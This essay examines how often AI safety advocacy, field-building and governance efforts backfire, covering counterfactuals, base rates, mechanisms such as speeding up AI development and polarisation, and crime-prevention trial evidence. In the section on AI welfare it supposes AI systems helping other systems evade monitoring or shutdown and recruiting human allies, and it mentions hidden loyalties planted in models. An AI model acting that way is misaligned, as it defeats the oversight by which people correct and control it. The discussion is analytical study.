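# How Often AI Safety Advocacy and Governance Efforts Backfire

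## What counts as backfiring, and what a base rate can show

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including, in the worst case, human extinction. Part of this work is technical research on AI systems, and the rest is attempts to change what people, companies and governments do about AI. People in the field usually divide these attempts into advocacy, field-building and governance, though the three overlap.

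Advocacy is public campaigning. In September 2026, for example, an American campaign group asked supporters to write to Congress in favour of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules, and create a cabinet-level agency to monitor AI systems. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain has the same basic aim.

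Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people to work on AI safety. For instance, the nonprofit MATS Research runs fellowships for new researchers. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes one that offered ten weeks of mentorship from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, with a $5,000 monthly stipend and an $8,000 monthly computing budget.

Governance work means designing both the rules for AI developers and the bodies that enforce them. California's SB 53, for example, requires public reporting of safety evaluations. Drafting such a law is governance work, while rallying voters behind it is advocacy.

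Some people who do this work are unsure whether it helps. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has put the odds that his own efforts do more good than harm only slightly above even. Whether he is right is partly a question of fact, but answering it first requires deciding what counts as harm and what to compare the result with.

### Four outcomes that people often confuse

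An effort backfires when it makes the outcome its organisers wanted to improve worse than it would otherwise have been. Hillman (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Legal Backfire*, applied nearly the same test to laws, saying that a law backfires if it produces the direct opposite of at least one result its makers intended. Public health researchers call backfiring a "paradoxical effect".

*'Dark logic'* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) describes a likely case of backfiring. The Young People's Development Programme offered mentoring, extra education, arts and sports to 13- to 15-year-olds across England whom teachers and social workers thought at risk. One of its goals was to reduce teenage pregnancy. Evaluators compared 27 programme sites with 27 similar places without it, and found nearly four times as many pregnancies among girls in the programme. They had not assigned the sites at random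 and lost touch with many of the teenagers, so they concluded only that the programme was "at best ineffective and probably harmful".

Three milder outcomes are often called backfiring too. The simplest is no effect. Teles and Schmitt (2011) point out in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that most political campaigns fail to get what they ask for. American environmentalists spent more than a decade and a great deal of money campaigning for a national cap on carbon emissions, and their bill never reached the Senate floor. The campaign failed, and perhaps wasted money that could have done good elsewhere, but it backfired only if the climate or climate policy ended up worse than it would have been without the campaign.

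An effort can also achieve its aim and do some damage elsewhere. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* (Oxman, Chesire and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of direct instruction, a teaching method that critics say may improve academic results but reduce creativity. If the gain outweighs the loss, the method is still a good idea despite this harmful side effect.

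Backlash is organised or popular opposition that an effort provokes. It is easy to see and tends to dominate the news, but it may not change the result. US airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulphur dioxide emissions both met strong opposition at first. According to Teles and Schmitt, both policies survived because they generated support once they were in place.

These distinctions have a long history in political argument. In a 1991 passage that appears in *Reactionary rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman sorted the standard objections to reform into claims that it makes the problem worse (perversity), changes nothing (futility), or endangers something valuable (jeopardy). The perversity charge has a particular advantage in debate. As Hillman notes, supporters of a law can answer a complaint about costs by pointing to its benefits, but they can answer a claim of backfire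 only by disputing the facts. Hillman went through many such claims about American laws and found that critics of the laws had made almost all of them, and that proven backfires were much rarer than the claims. That is a good reason to want evidence before accepting any particular claim that an AI safety effort backfired, but not a reason to think that such efforts are safe.

Whether a harm counts as a side effect or a backfire also depends on how broad the aim is. Suppose a fellowship trains 50 safety researchers and ten of them go on to speed up AI development at a large company. If the aim was to produce more safety researchers, the fellowship succeeded and had a side effect. But the ten count against the broader aim of reducing danger from AI, and by that test the fellowship may have backfired. People in AI safety mostly want researchers and laws for the sake of lower risk, so the broader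 test is the one that matters in the end, though it is much harder to apply.

A law can backfire through its design alone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) mathematically models a regulator, a company that builds general-purpose AI, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard can backfire when the regulator imposes it only on the specialists. Suitable standards for both the company and the specialists raise safety and performance above their levels without regulation. Because this result comes from a model, it shows that this kind of backfire is possible but not how often it happens.

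### One campaign, several verdicts

Whether a campaign backfired can depend heavily on what its outcome is compared with. In an invented example, campaigners in one state persuade a legislator to introduce a bill requiring AI companies to submit to independent audits before they release a new model. The companies are alarmed and set up a well-funded lobby, and the bill fails. Two years later the legislature passes a weaker law that only requires companies to publish the results of their own tests.

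Whether the campaign backfired depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the campaigners done nothing. Suppose experts rate the protection each law gives from 0 to 10. Having no law scores 0, the weak law scores 3, and a moderate law with some outside inspection would have scored 5. If the state would otherwise have had no law, the campaign raised the score by 3 points. But if a committee was quietly working on the moderate law until the fight over audits made the subject too controversial, the campaign lowered the score by 2 points, so it backfired.

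Nobody can rerun the two years, so an evaluator can only estimate the probability, p, that the moderate law would have passed without the campaign. The campaign's expected effect is 3 − 5p, which is positive if p is below 0.6 and negative if p is above it. An evaluator who puts p at 0.5 gets +0.5, and a colleague who puts it at 0.7 gets −0.5. They agree on everything that happened but disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative. Uncertainty about this is called sign uncertainty, and much of the dispute about AI safety work is of this kind.

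Whether the lobby counts as backfiring also depends on what the companies would have done without the campaign. If they would have set it up anyway because of bills in other states, the campaign is not to blame.

Some writers use a stricter comparison. Bavli (2023), in *When Public Health Goes Wrong*, counts a decision as a public health error if its consequences were substantially worse than those of an alternative officials could have chosen. By that standard, a campaign that gained 3 points would be an error if private negotiation could have gained 5, but it would not be a backfire, because it did better than doing nothing. Complaints that a campaign "did harm" often mean only that a different campaign would have done better.

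Whether an effort backfired also depends on which outcome is measured. A campaign may raise public concern about AI, turn one political party against regulation, and leave companies testing their models no more carefully than before. Evaluators will call it a success if they measure public concern, but a backfire if they measure support across both parties. Laws have the same problem. Hillman observes that most laws have several goals, and that critics can pick the goal that is hardest to measure and say the law has failed there.

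Whether an effort seems to have backfired also depends on when it is judged. At the end of the first year, the campaigners have no law and a rich new opponent, which looks bad. Their position looks better after the weak law passes, and ten years later it could look either way. Teles and Schmitt warn that a partial reform often lets politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, while it exhausts the people who were pushing for more. Early wins can also rouse opponents. On the other hand, the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment failed to change the American constitution but still led to court decisions that achieved much of what it wanted. Reforms that pass can also be undone, as the Tax Reform Act of 1986 gradually was over the following years.

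### How trials stand in for the counterfactual

Researchers who study programmes for individuals can get around some of this with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the programme and who goes into a control group without it. The two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the control group shows roughly what would have happened to the others without the programme. The evaluators of the English youth programme could not do this because officials had already chosen the sites by competitive tender, and the programme's developers thought that randomly assigning individual teenagers would break up groups of friends.

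A programme's effect size is the difference it makes. Researchers often state it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals differ from one another. In an imaginary programme against truancy, pupils miss an average of 11 days of school a year, while pupils in the control group miss 10. The standard deviation is 5 days, so the effect size is 0.2 standard deviations in the harmful direction.

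That gap could be luck. With 100 pupils in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of a day or more, in either direction, about one time in six. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. They would therefore report a null result, meaning that they could not distinguish the gap from no effect. With 1,000 pupils in each group, chance would almost never produce a one-day gap, so they would report significant harm from an equally bad programme. A null result from a small trial therefore does not rule out a backfire.

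Chance also produces false alarms. In 100 trials of programmes that have no effect, about five will give significant results, and two or three of those will point towards harm. If significant harm appears in 3% of a large number of trials, that is about what one would expect if none of the programmes did any harm.

Evaluators also miss harms because they do not look for them. Bonell and colleagues read 43 protocols, or study plans, from projects that the main British funder of public health evaluations had supported since 2010. Fourteen did not mention harm, and another 17 considered only whether an outcome already under study might get worse. Oxman and colleagues report a similar gap in research on teaching people to think critically about health claims, where one of 35 reports of quantitative studies assessed a potential adverse effect. This neglect hides side effects more than it hides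 backfire in the strict sense. Researchers who measure truancy will notice if it rises, whether or not they expected it to, but they will not notice that pupils have become more anxious unless they ask.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened, and the reference class is the set of cases treated as comparable. If historians studied 200 campaigns for new laws and judged that 10 had backfired, the base rate would be 5%. That would also be a sensible first guess at the next campaign's chance of backfiring, before looking at its details.

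But a campaign for an AI law has more in common with past campaigns to regulate new technologies than with campaigns for school funding. Suppose that only 12 of the 200 concerned new technologies and that 3 of those backfired, giving a base rate of 25%. This narrower class is a better match, but it contains so few cases that the usual 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fits the data reasonably well, runs from about 5% to 57%. Choosing a class requires a judgement about which similarities matter, which statistics cannot settle. People who already have a view on AI regulation can easily choose the class that suits them. A base rate also depends on the verdict about each case, which in turn depends on somebody's estimate of what would have happened without the campaign.

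Even a perfect count of efforts would not show their size. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million in AI safety giving in 2025 by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, across 232 grants. Coefficient Giving's grants have ranged from $12,000 to $160 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million across 88 grants in the same year. If all 88 did some good and a single $160 million grant backfired, that grant would account for about 1% of the efforts but 82% of the money.

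Influence may follow yet another pattern, since cheap advice to the right official can matter more than an expensive training programme. A few large failures can therefore cancel many small successes, so the share of efforts that backfire is by itself weak evidence of whether the field as a whole does good.

### Why nobody has counted directly

Directly counting how often AI safety efforts backfire would require a list of efforts and an estimate of what would have happened without each one. Such estimates hardly exist even for field-building, where they should be easiest to make. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 training programmes and fellowships, including MATS. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, even though these programmes reject most applicants and hold their scores and contact details. No programme had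 specified its measures of success before a cohort began.

The programmes mostly publish what former participants say about themselves. In the MATS survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway. A graduate who gets a safety job adds to the field only if the employer could not have hired someone equally good, and none of the 17 programmes has published anything on whether employers could have done so.

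Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed. This would be cheap and would help a good deal, but it would still measure careers rather than safety. A representative of MATS replied that most of the value of AI safety work lies in reducing the risk of extinction, which no one can observe directly in the near term, and that nearer-term measures "might be highly misleading". People in the field disagree about whether some of its best-known technical work has made AI safer. A careful trial could show that a programme's graduates were more likely than the control group to hold safety jobs, even if the programme had increased the risk of extinction.

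Advocacy and governance are even harder to evaluate. Teles and Schmitt argue that the methods researchers use to evaluate clinics and job training are almost useless for political campaigns. Opponents adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. Many groups push for the same law, and no one can say which of them made the difference. Campaigners also cannot test a campaign in one place and then expand it if it works, as one might with a clinic. Campaigns for AI laws pose a further problem because they are few and recent.

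That leaves evidence from other fields. Social programmes have control groups and old arms-control campaigns have decades of hindsight, but AI safety has neither yet. Using this evidence means assuming that AI safety efforts are similar enough to those programmes and campaigns, which is more plausible for some efforts than for others. A fellowship for young researchers is somewhat like a youth programme, since both bring selected people together in the hope that they will influence one another for the better. A campaign to ban superintelligence is much less like a youth programme, so a rate borrowed from social programmes deserves less trust when applied to it.

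## How AI safety efforts could do net harm

In most accounts of how AI safety work could backfire, the work achieves its immediate aim, but companies, politicians or AI systems then respond in a way that does more harm than the work did good. For example, a new technique makes a model more reliable, and the company that owns the model spends the extra revenue on building a more dangerous one.

### Speeding up AI development

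A capabilities externality occurs when safety work unintentionally speeds up AI development. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways this could happen. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, which also tends to make them more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF makes models more likely to refuse harmful requests, but also better at ordinary tasks that customers pay for. The revenue can fund the training of the next model, and a more useful model can also help engineers build it.

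Safety research can also produce ideas for stronger systems. One team credited mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, with inspiring its method for enabling language models to handle longer texts. Researchers who mainly want more powerful AI may describe their projects as safety work to get funding. And warnings about AI's power can make people want to build it. Concern about AI risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

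Safety work that speeds up AI does net harm only if it advances dangerous capabilities more than the safeguards against them. A technique that brings powerful AI forward by a month but gives developers a year's worth of extra protection probably does more good than harm. Guest and colleagues also point out that so many people are deliberately trying to build more capable AI that accidental contributions may add little.

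In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said he expects that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies. If he is right, safety researchers' accidental contributions to that progress probably matter even less.

### Turning people against the cause

If voters come to associate AI safety with one party, politicians in the other may oppose measures they would once have accepted. Karnofsky thinks polarisation is a greater danger in AI than in global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, whatever one group tries to do, some other coalition is trying to do the opposite. A safety advocate can also cause harm through something as small as annoying the wrong person.

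A campaign can win a lot of support for a policy and still lose the votes needed to pass it. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes out of 100, and 62 legislators from both parties would quietly vote for it. If a campaign makes 30 of them enthusiastic but drives five away, the bill gets 57 votes and fails, even if polls show that public concern has risen.

But those 62 quiet supporters may not exist. Without a campaign, a bill on an obscure subject might never reach a vote. The parties could also have divided over AI anyway, because it affects jobs, trade and national security.

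### False assurance and earlier deployment

Weak safety work can reassure people who ought to stay worried. For example, a company might run an inadequate test, the model passes, and regulators skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. This does net harm only if someone relies on the test and the skipped precautions would have given more protection than the test. Karnofsky adds that a promising-looking technique can draw researchers away from one that would have worked. Guest and colleagues suggest using outside auditors, saying openly whether a technique will still work on more capable systems, and keeping the ability to withdraw a model after release.

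Better safety can lead to a harmful release even when everyone judges the risk correctly. A developer may bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may want to release a model while the risk to everyone else is still too high. Guest and colleagues call this a dangerous valley. In an invented example, releasing a model is worth 10 to its developer and 50 to society as a whole, including the developer. A catastrophe would do 1,000 of harm to society, including 100 to the developer. The developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 5%.

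At a 12% chance, the developer withholds the model. Safety research then lowers the chance to 8%, so the developer releases the model, and society's expected gain falls from 0 to 50 − 80 = −30. If the research had lowered the chance to 3%, society's expected gain would have been 20. Partial progress is worse than none here only because it stopped too soon and no regulator blocked the release. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing for this reason, and they expect alignment work to be highly beneficial overall if funders guard against such problems.

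In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if they cannot. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see a serious unsolved problem, so solving that problem brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they cannot see.

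Suppose leaders won't release an AI system until problem A is solved, which researchers would normally do in 2032. Almost no leader has heard of problem B, which a few specialists will solve in 2031. If extra money and talent solve A by 2030, leaders will release the system with B unsolved. Wei Dai concludes that it is better to work on problems like B, which he calls illegible, above all by making leaders aware of them. His examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include the concentration of resources and power after human-level AI arrives, and the need for AI systems that are competent at philosophy.

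Wei Dai's argument grew out of his unease about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic. Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of its AI model, Claude. One reader of Wei Dai's post replied that Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model because the document describing its intended character was poor. If Carlsmith stayed away, the reader argued, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

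Another reader doubted that leaders wait for solutions at all. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Wei Dai answered that his argument then applies only to problems that do delay a release. This keeps the argument logically sound but narrows its scope, since there may be few such problems.

Delay helps only if people make good use of the extra time. Karnofsky doubts that they would have done much with it ten years ago, though he would welcome a slowdown now. Researchers may also need to solve some visible problems before they can solve hidden ones. For example, they may have to align current models before they can learn how to align much more capable ones, an objection Wei Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF.

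### Controlling AI without concentrating power

Many people in AI safety fear both loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop them, and a small group using AI to seize power. Measures that reduce one of these risks can increase the other. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies makes it easier to supervise, but gives those companies enormous power. If AI is spread widely instead, it is harder for anyone to dominate, but more developers could lose control of a dangerous system.

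In *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on backfire in AI safety, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes that small groups with great power have usually been bad for everyone else. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, points out that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

Estimates of the chance of losing control of AI differ so widely that they can reverse the verdict on a policy. Suppose a policy halves that chance but raises the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by one percentage point. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50% would expect the policy to prevent 25 percentage points of risk, far more than it adds. At an estimate of 0.1%, it would prevent only 0.05 points and so do net harm. The policy breaks even at an estimate of 2%.

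Some measures reduce both risks. Karnofsky favours security that stops attackers from giving a model hidden loyalties, because the attackers could be people or other AI systems. Wiblin suggests developing policies in both directions and choosing between them later. But Karnofsky warns that giving a government the option to use a power is not neutral, since nobody knows who will hold office when the government decides whether to use it.

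### Harming AI systems or making enemies of them

AI systems themselves may be able to suffer or have interests that matter morally. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) says there is a "realistic, non-negligible chance" that this will be true of some systems in the near future. Standard safety methods include confining, monitoring, modifying and shutting down AI systems, and *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that earlier work classes all four as harms on their face. Many safety tests also deceive a model about its situation.

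Safety methods would do net harm in this way only if the AI systems had morally important interests, the methods seriously damaged those interests, and the damage exceeded what people and other AI systems gain from safety. Nobody knows how to measure any of this well. Such damage counts as a backfire only if the work aims at a good future for AI systems as well as humans.

Hostility between humans and AI is a separate danger, even if AI systems feel nothing. A system that treats monitoring or shutdown as wrong might help other systems avoid them. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* raises this possibility but notes that researchers have not established the link in current models. Karnofsky imagines AI systems winning human allies by complaining of unfair treatment, and suggests treating them as well as possible, partly to remove the grounds for that complaint.

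Protecting AI welfare may be compatible with safety. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that if AI systems have states resembling welfare, those states will affect behaviour, so safety researchers have reason to study them whether or not AI is conscious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports an expert proposal to give AI systems contract, property and tort rights, which might protect both them and humans. But the proposal could backfire, because property rights could also help a hostile system acquire resources.

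### Karnofsky's odds and Byrnes's reply

Karnofsky has thought about many of these mechanisms and concludes that nobody should feel sure of doing good. When Wiblin asked whether well-defined safety projects now had a 60% chance of helping or closer to 51%, Karnofsky said, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He meant that the chance of doing good was barely above 50%, but he still called AI safety a great cause.

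His main reason is that too many considerations pull in opposite directions. Reducing the danger from AI can increase the danger from people who control it. Most policies centralise or decentralise power, and either could be a mistake. Technical research also influences policy, because it affects how solvable the problem looks. He also thinks people overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that each new consideration they discover tends to push the odds of doing good closer to even.

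Karnofsky was judging effects on the whole future, over billions of years. By that standard, he said, even handing out malaria bed nets has close to a 50% chance of doing harm. He found 60/40 more reasonable for narrower aims.

He also thought that greatly expanding every kind of safety work would have better odds of doing good than a single project. For example, if 10,000 independent projects each have a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, there is about a 98% chance that they do good overall. Real projects are not independent, though, and if they all rely on the same mistaken theory, adding more of them will not help.

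When he was interviewed in July 2025, Karnofsky was a member of technical staff at Anthropic. He advised the company on preparing for risks from advanced AI, and much of his work concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in the company. This stake is a reason for caution about his claim that safety-minded people do little harm by working at AI companies, but less of a reason to doubt his remarks about sign uncertainty, which also apply to his own work.

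Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is much more confident about technical work. Some years before Karnofsky's interview, he compared safety research to preparing for a complicated board game. One team spends an hour studying the rules, while an equally skilled team throws the rulebook away and watches television. The first team may come up with some bad strategies, but Byrnes would still bet on it. For example, he thought it clearly better for someone to study the effects of a programmer's sign error than for nobody to study them. OpenAI researchers once made such an error while training GPT-2, an early language model, and rewarded it for the text that human raters liked least.

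Byrnes thinks most technical safety work is positive on some plausible views and harmless on the rest, though he accepts that some is good on certain assumptions and bad on others. He would abandon a project with a clear benefit only if it had a comparably clear and specific danger. A critic replied that such dangers are common, since work that prevents human extinction could make an even worse future more likely. They disagreed mainly about how many projects fall into each group, and neither had counted them.

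The two positions are closer than they sound, because Byrnes was talking about expected value, the probability-weighted average of outcomes, while Karnofsky was talking about the chance of doing good. A project with a 51% chance of helping can have a high expected value if the stakes are large enough. Byrnes also limited his optimism to technical research, and said he would not be surprised if far more governance projects had an uncertain sign, meaning they could do either net good or net harm. That matches the experience of Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI governance grants at the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Whenever he looked into an AI-related project, he found it nearly as likely to do net harm as net good. He therefore mostly funded research and the training of new people, although training people can also speed up AI development.

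### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most people in AI safety have good judgement, the projects that happen may be worse than the average proposal. Some actions can go ahead if just one person or group decides to take them. For instance, any researcher who finds a dangerous technique can publish it, even if every colleague thinks that would be a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful actions too likely even when everyone means well.

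In their model, each actor estimates an action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, an actor goes ahead only when the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With twenty, it is 97%.

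The same model can give a backfire rate. Suppose the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that half of the actions would do harm. If a single actor judges each one, 25% of the actions that go ahead are harmful. If any of five actors can go ahead, the share is 40%. These percentages depend entirely on the assumptions, but they show how a growing field could backfire more often even if nobody's judgement got worse.

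Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for example by accepting a majority vote. If the five actors decided by majority vote, they would approve the action worth −1 only about 3% of the time. Voting helps much less if they all make the same mistake, which is likely in a small field whose members read the same arguments. The curse also causes good options to be blocked too often when any one group can veto them, as with a compromise that needs every campaign group's support.

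How far this applies to AI safety depends on the kind of work. One group can publish a risky finding or publicly attack a company, but it cannot pass a law alone. Many celebrated acts were also unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, though they suggest people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against the idea that unilateral action is usually harmful.

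### Merton and Hirschman on unintended consequences

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton explained why deliberate actions have results that nobody expected. People may know too little, wrongly assume that what worked before will work again, or want the immediate result so much that they ignore later ones. Commitment to a moral principle can also stop them from considering consequences. A public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. For example, a warning about powerful AI can make someone want to build it. Merton stressed that unforeseen consequences are not necessarily bad.

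Opponents of reform have often assumed that it would backfire. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Hirschman traced this "perversity" argument through two centuries of political debate. Critics of the French Revolution said that pursuing liberty would produce tyranny, and critics of poor relief said it would create more poverty. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects sometimes happen, but objected that opponents alleged them habitually, whatever the reform, and often with little evidence.

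Most people who worry about backfire in AI safety support it, so they have less motive to exaggerate, but they can invent a plausible story as easily as critics can. The opposite story is often plausible too. Safety research might speed up AI by making it more useful, or slow it down by revealing dangers that alarm regulators. A campaign might divide the parties, or it might put AI on the agenda of both. A longer list of mechanisms gives evaluators more harms to look for but does not show how often any of them happens.

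## Trials of social programmes and how often they found harm

Researchers have counted backfires most carefully in crime prevention, where they have compared hundreds of programmes with control groups. Most of these programmes had sensible aims and well-meaning staff, but a few still seem to have led people into crime. The real share may be several times larger than the share counted.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

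In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor at Harvard, founded a project to prevent boys from becoming offenders. He had read that 80% of the men who left one Massachusetts reformatory offended again. His project became the first randomised trial in criminology (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022, *Cohort Profile*).

Cabot's staff recruited 650 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. Teachers considered about half of them difficult and the rest average. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 characteristics, from physical health to aggressiveness, and paired similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair joined the programme.

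A paid counsellor visited each boy in the programme about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. The counsellors tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The control group got no special help. In 1942 wartime shortages forced the staff to drop 72 pairs, which left 506 boys. The programme ended in 1945.

The programme seemed at first to have had no effect. By 1948, 96 of the 325 boys originally in the programme had appeared in court, compared with 92 in the control group. By 1956, 107 of the remaining 253 had been convicted of a serious crime, compared with 95 in the control group, although the programme group had fewer convictions in total. None of these differences was significant.

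The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again between 1975 and 1979, about 30 years after the programme ended. This time the programme group was significantly worse off on seven measures. Among men who had committed at least one crime, those from the programme were more likely to have committed another. Men from the programme were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder such as high blood pressure, and to have died before the age of 35. They had less prestigious jobs and were more likely to find their work unsatisfying.

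McCord's evidence had weaknesses. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane point out that she kept some men in her analysis whose matched partners she could not find, which could bias the comparison if the missing men were unusual. She dropped the incomplete pairs from a later analysis, published in 1981, and still reported harm. The programme group may also have started out slightly worse off. Another criminologist, Denise Gottfredson, found small differences in the control group's favour on 19 of 20 characteristics measured before the programme began.

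A later follow-up made the harm look less certain. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, searched death records 72 years after the programme ended and found no significant difference in when or how the men died. They concluded that the earlier harm had not persisted.

Their estimates do not rule it out, though. They estimated the death rate at any given age to be 18% higher in the programme group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. For deaths before 40, the interval ran from about half the control group's risk to more than twice that risk. The researchers have not yet published results on crime in old age. The trial shows fairly clearly that five years of friendly attention did not reduce crime. The programme probably also did some harm by middle age, but the amount is very uncertain.

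McCord first suspected that the programme had raised the boys' expectations and that later life had disappointed them, and she found some support for this. She later blamed the summer camps. Most of the harm seemed to be among boys who had gone to camp, where they had plenty of free time to impress one another by misbehaving. But counsellors chose which boys to send, so they may have picked boys already heading for trouble.

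Researchers still disagree about this explanation, which they call deviancy training. A team that observed nearly 400 activities at an after-school programme found that young people often showed approval when others misbehaved, especially when the activity was loosely organised. But 17 of 18 statistical tests on trials of group treatment gave no support to the idea that it makes teenagers more antisocial. Critics also point out that a few hours in a group add little to the influence of the friends a teenager sees every day.

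### Scared Straight

The case against Scared Straight programmes is stronger because researchers have tested them repeatedly. The programmes tried to frighten teenagers away from crime by taking them into prisons, where violent inmates confronted them and described life inside in graphic detail.

Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed seven trials of prison visits for teenagers. In two, the teenagers who visited a prison committed significantly more crime than the control group. In the other five, the visitors also committed more crime, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the visits had no effect, each trial would be about equally likely to find more or less crime among the visitors, and all seven would find more only about once in 128 times. The reviewers concluded that the visits probably make young people more likely to offend again, as Stevenson notes in *Cause,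 Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023).

Staff ran the programmes as planned, so bad management does not explain the result. James Finckenauer, who evaluated the New Jersey programme, suggested that some teenagers may have found the prisoners glamorous. Others may have taken the intimidation as a challenge and gone out to prove they were not scared.

### Twenty-two harmful results out of 645

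Famous failures do not show how common failure is. Welsh and Rocque (2014) tried to measure this in *When Crime Prevention Harms*, using 15 systematic reviews, which are attempts to find every study on a question that meets set standards. The reviews included unpublished studies, and every study had a control group.

Together they covered 574 studies of programmes aimed at individuals, with 645 separate estimates of the effect on offending. Of these estimates, 22 (3.4%) were significantly harmful, 60.6% were null and 36% were significantly beneficial. The harmful estimates each came from a different study, so about one study in 26 found harm.

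The harmful results came from eight of the 15 reviews. Scared Straight had the highest rate, with two harmful results in seven studies. The next highest rates were for follow-up visits by police or social workers after a report of family violence (two in ten) and military-style boot camps (five in 32). Seven kinds of programme had no harmful results, including mentoring, training for parents of young children, and cognitive-behavioural therapy for offenders.

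Welsh and Rocque warn that a harmful result does not always mean a harmful programme, because ten of the 22 studies also reported good or null effects on other outcomes. Their count also leaves out some studies that found harm, such as the Cambridge-Somerville study, which none of the 15 reviews included.

The number of programmes counted as harmful also depended on when outcomes were measured. Three years after a programme for disruptive boys in Montréal, mothers rated the boys who took part as more delinquent than those in the control group. Teachers and the boys themselves reported no such difference, and later follow-ups found no harm. Welsh and Rocque used the latest follow-up available, so they did not count the programme as harmful.

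### Estimates from other fields

Other tallies show similar results, but most do not separate harmful programmes from ineffective ones. In 2008 David Anderson, then at the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy in Washington, estimated that 75% or more of rigorously tested social programmes had small or no effects, and that some had negative effects. Anderson's *Proven programs are the exception, not the rule* gives the example of after-school programmes at 26 American elementary schools. They did not improve academic results, and more of the children were suspended or got into other disciplinary trouble than in the control group.

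Straight Talk on Evidence, a website about programme evaluation, reports that close to 90% of 90 educational programmes had "weak or no positive effects" in trials for the US Department of Education's research arm. That category would include any programme that made pupils worse readers as well as those that did nothing, so the figure doesn't show how many backfired.

80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?* gives a clearer figure from the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that summarises research on teaching. In 2017 the foundation had reasonably good evidence on 31 kinds of educational programme, and two of them (6%) had a negative effect on average. These averages can hide individual failures, since tutoring would still look good if one scheme set pupils back and ten others helped them.

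After speaking to Anderson and two other specialists, 80,000 Hours concluded that perhaps 1% to 10% of individual projects have negative effects. They judged this range informally rather than calculating it, but Welsh and Rocque's figure falls well within it.

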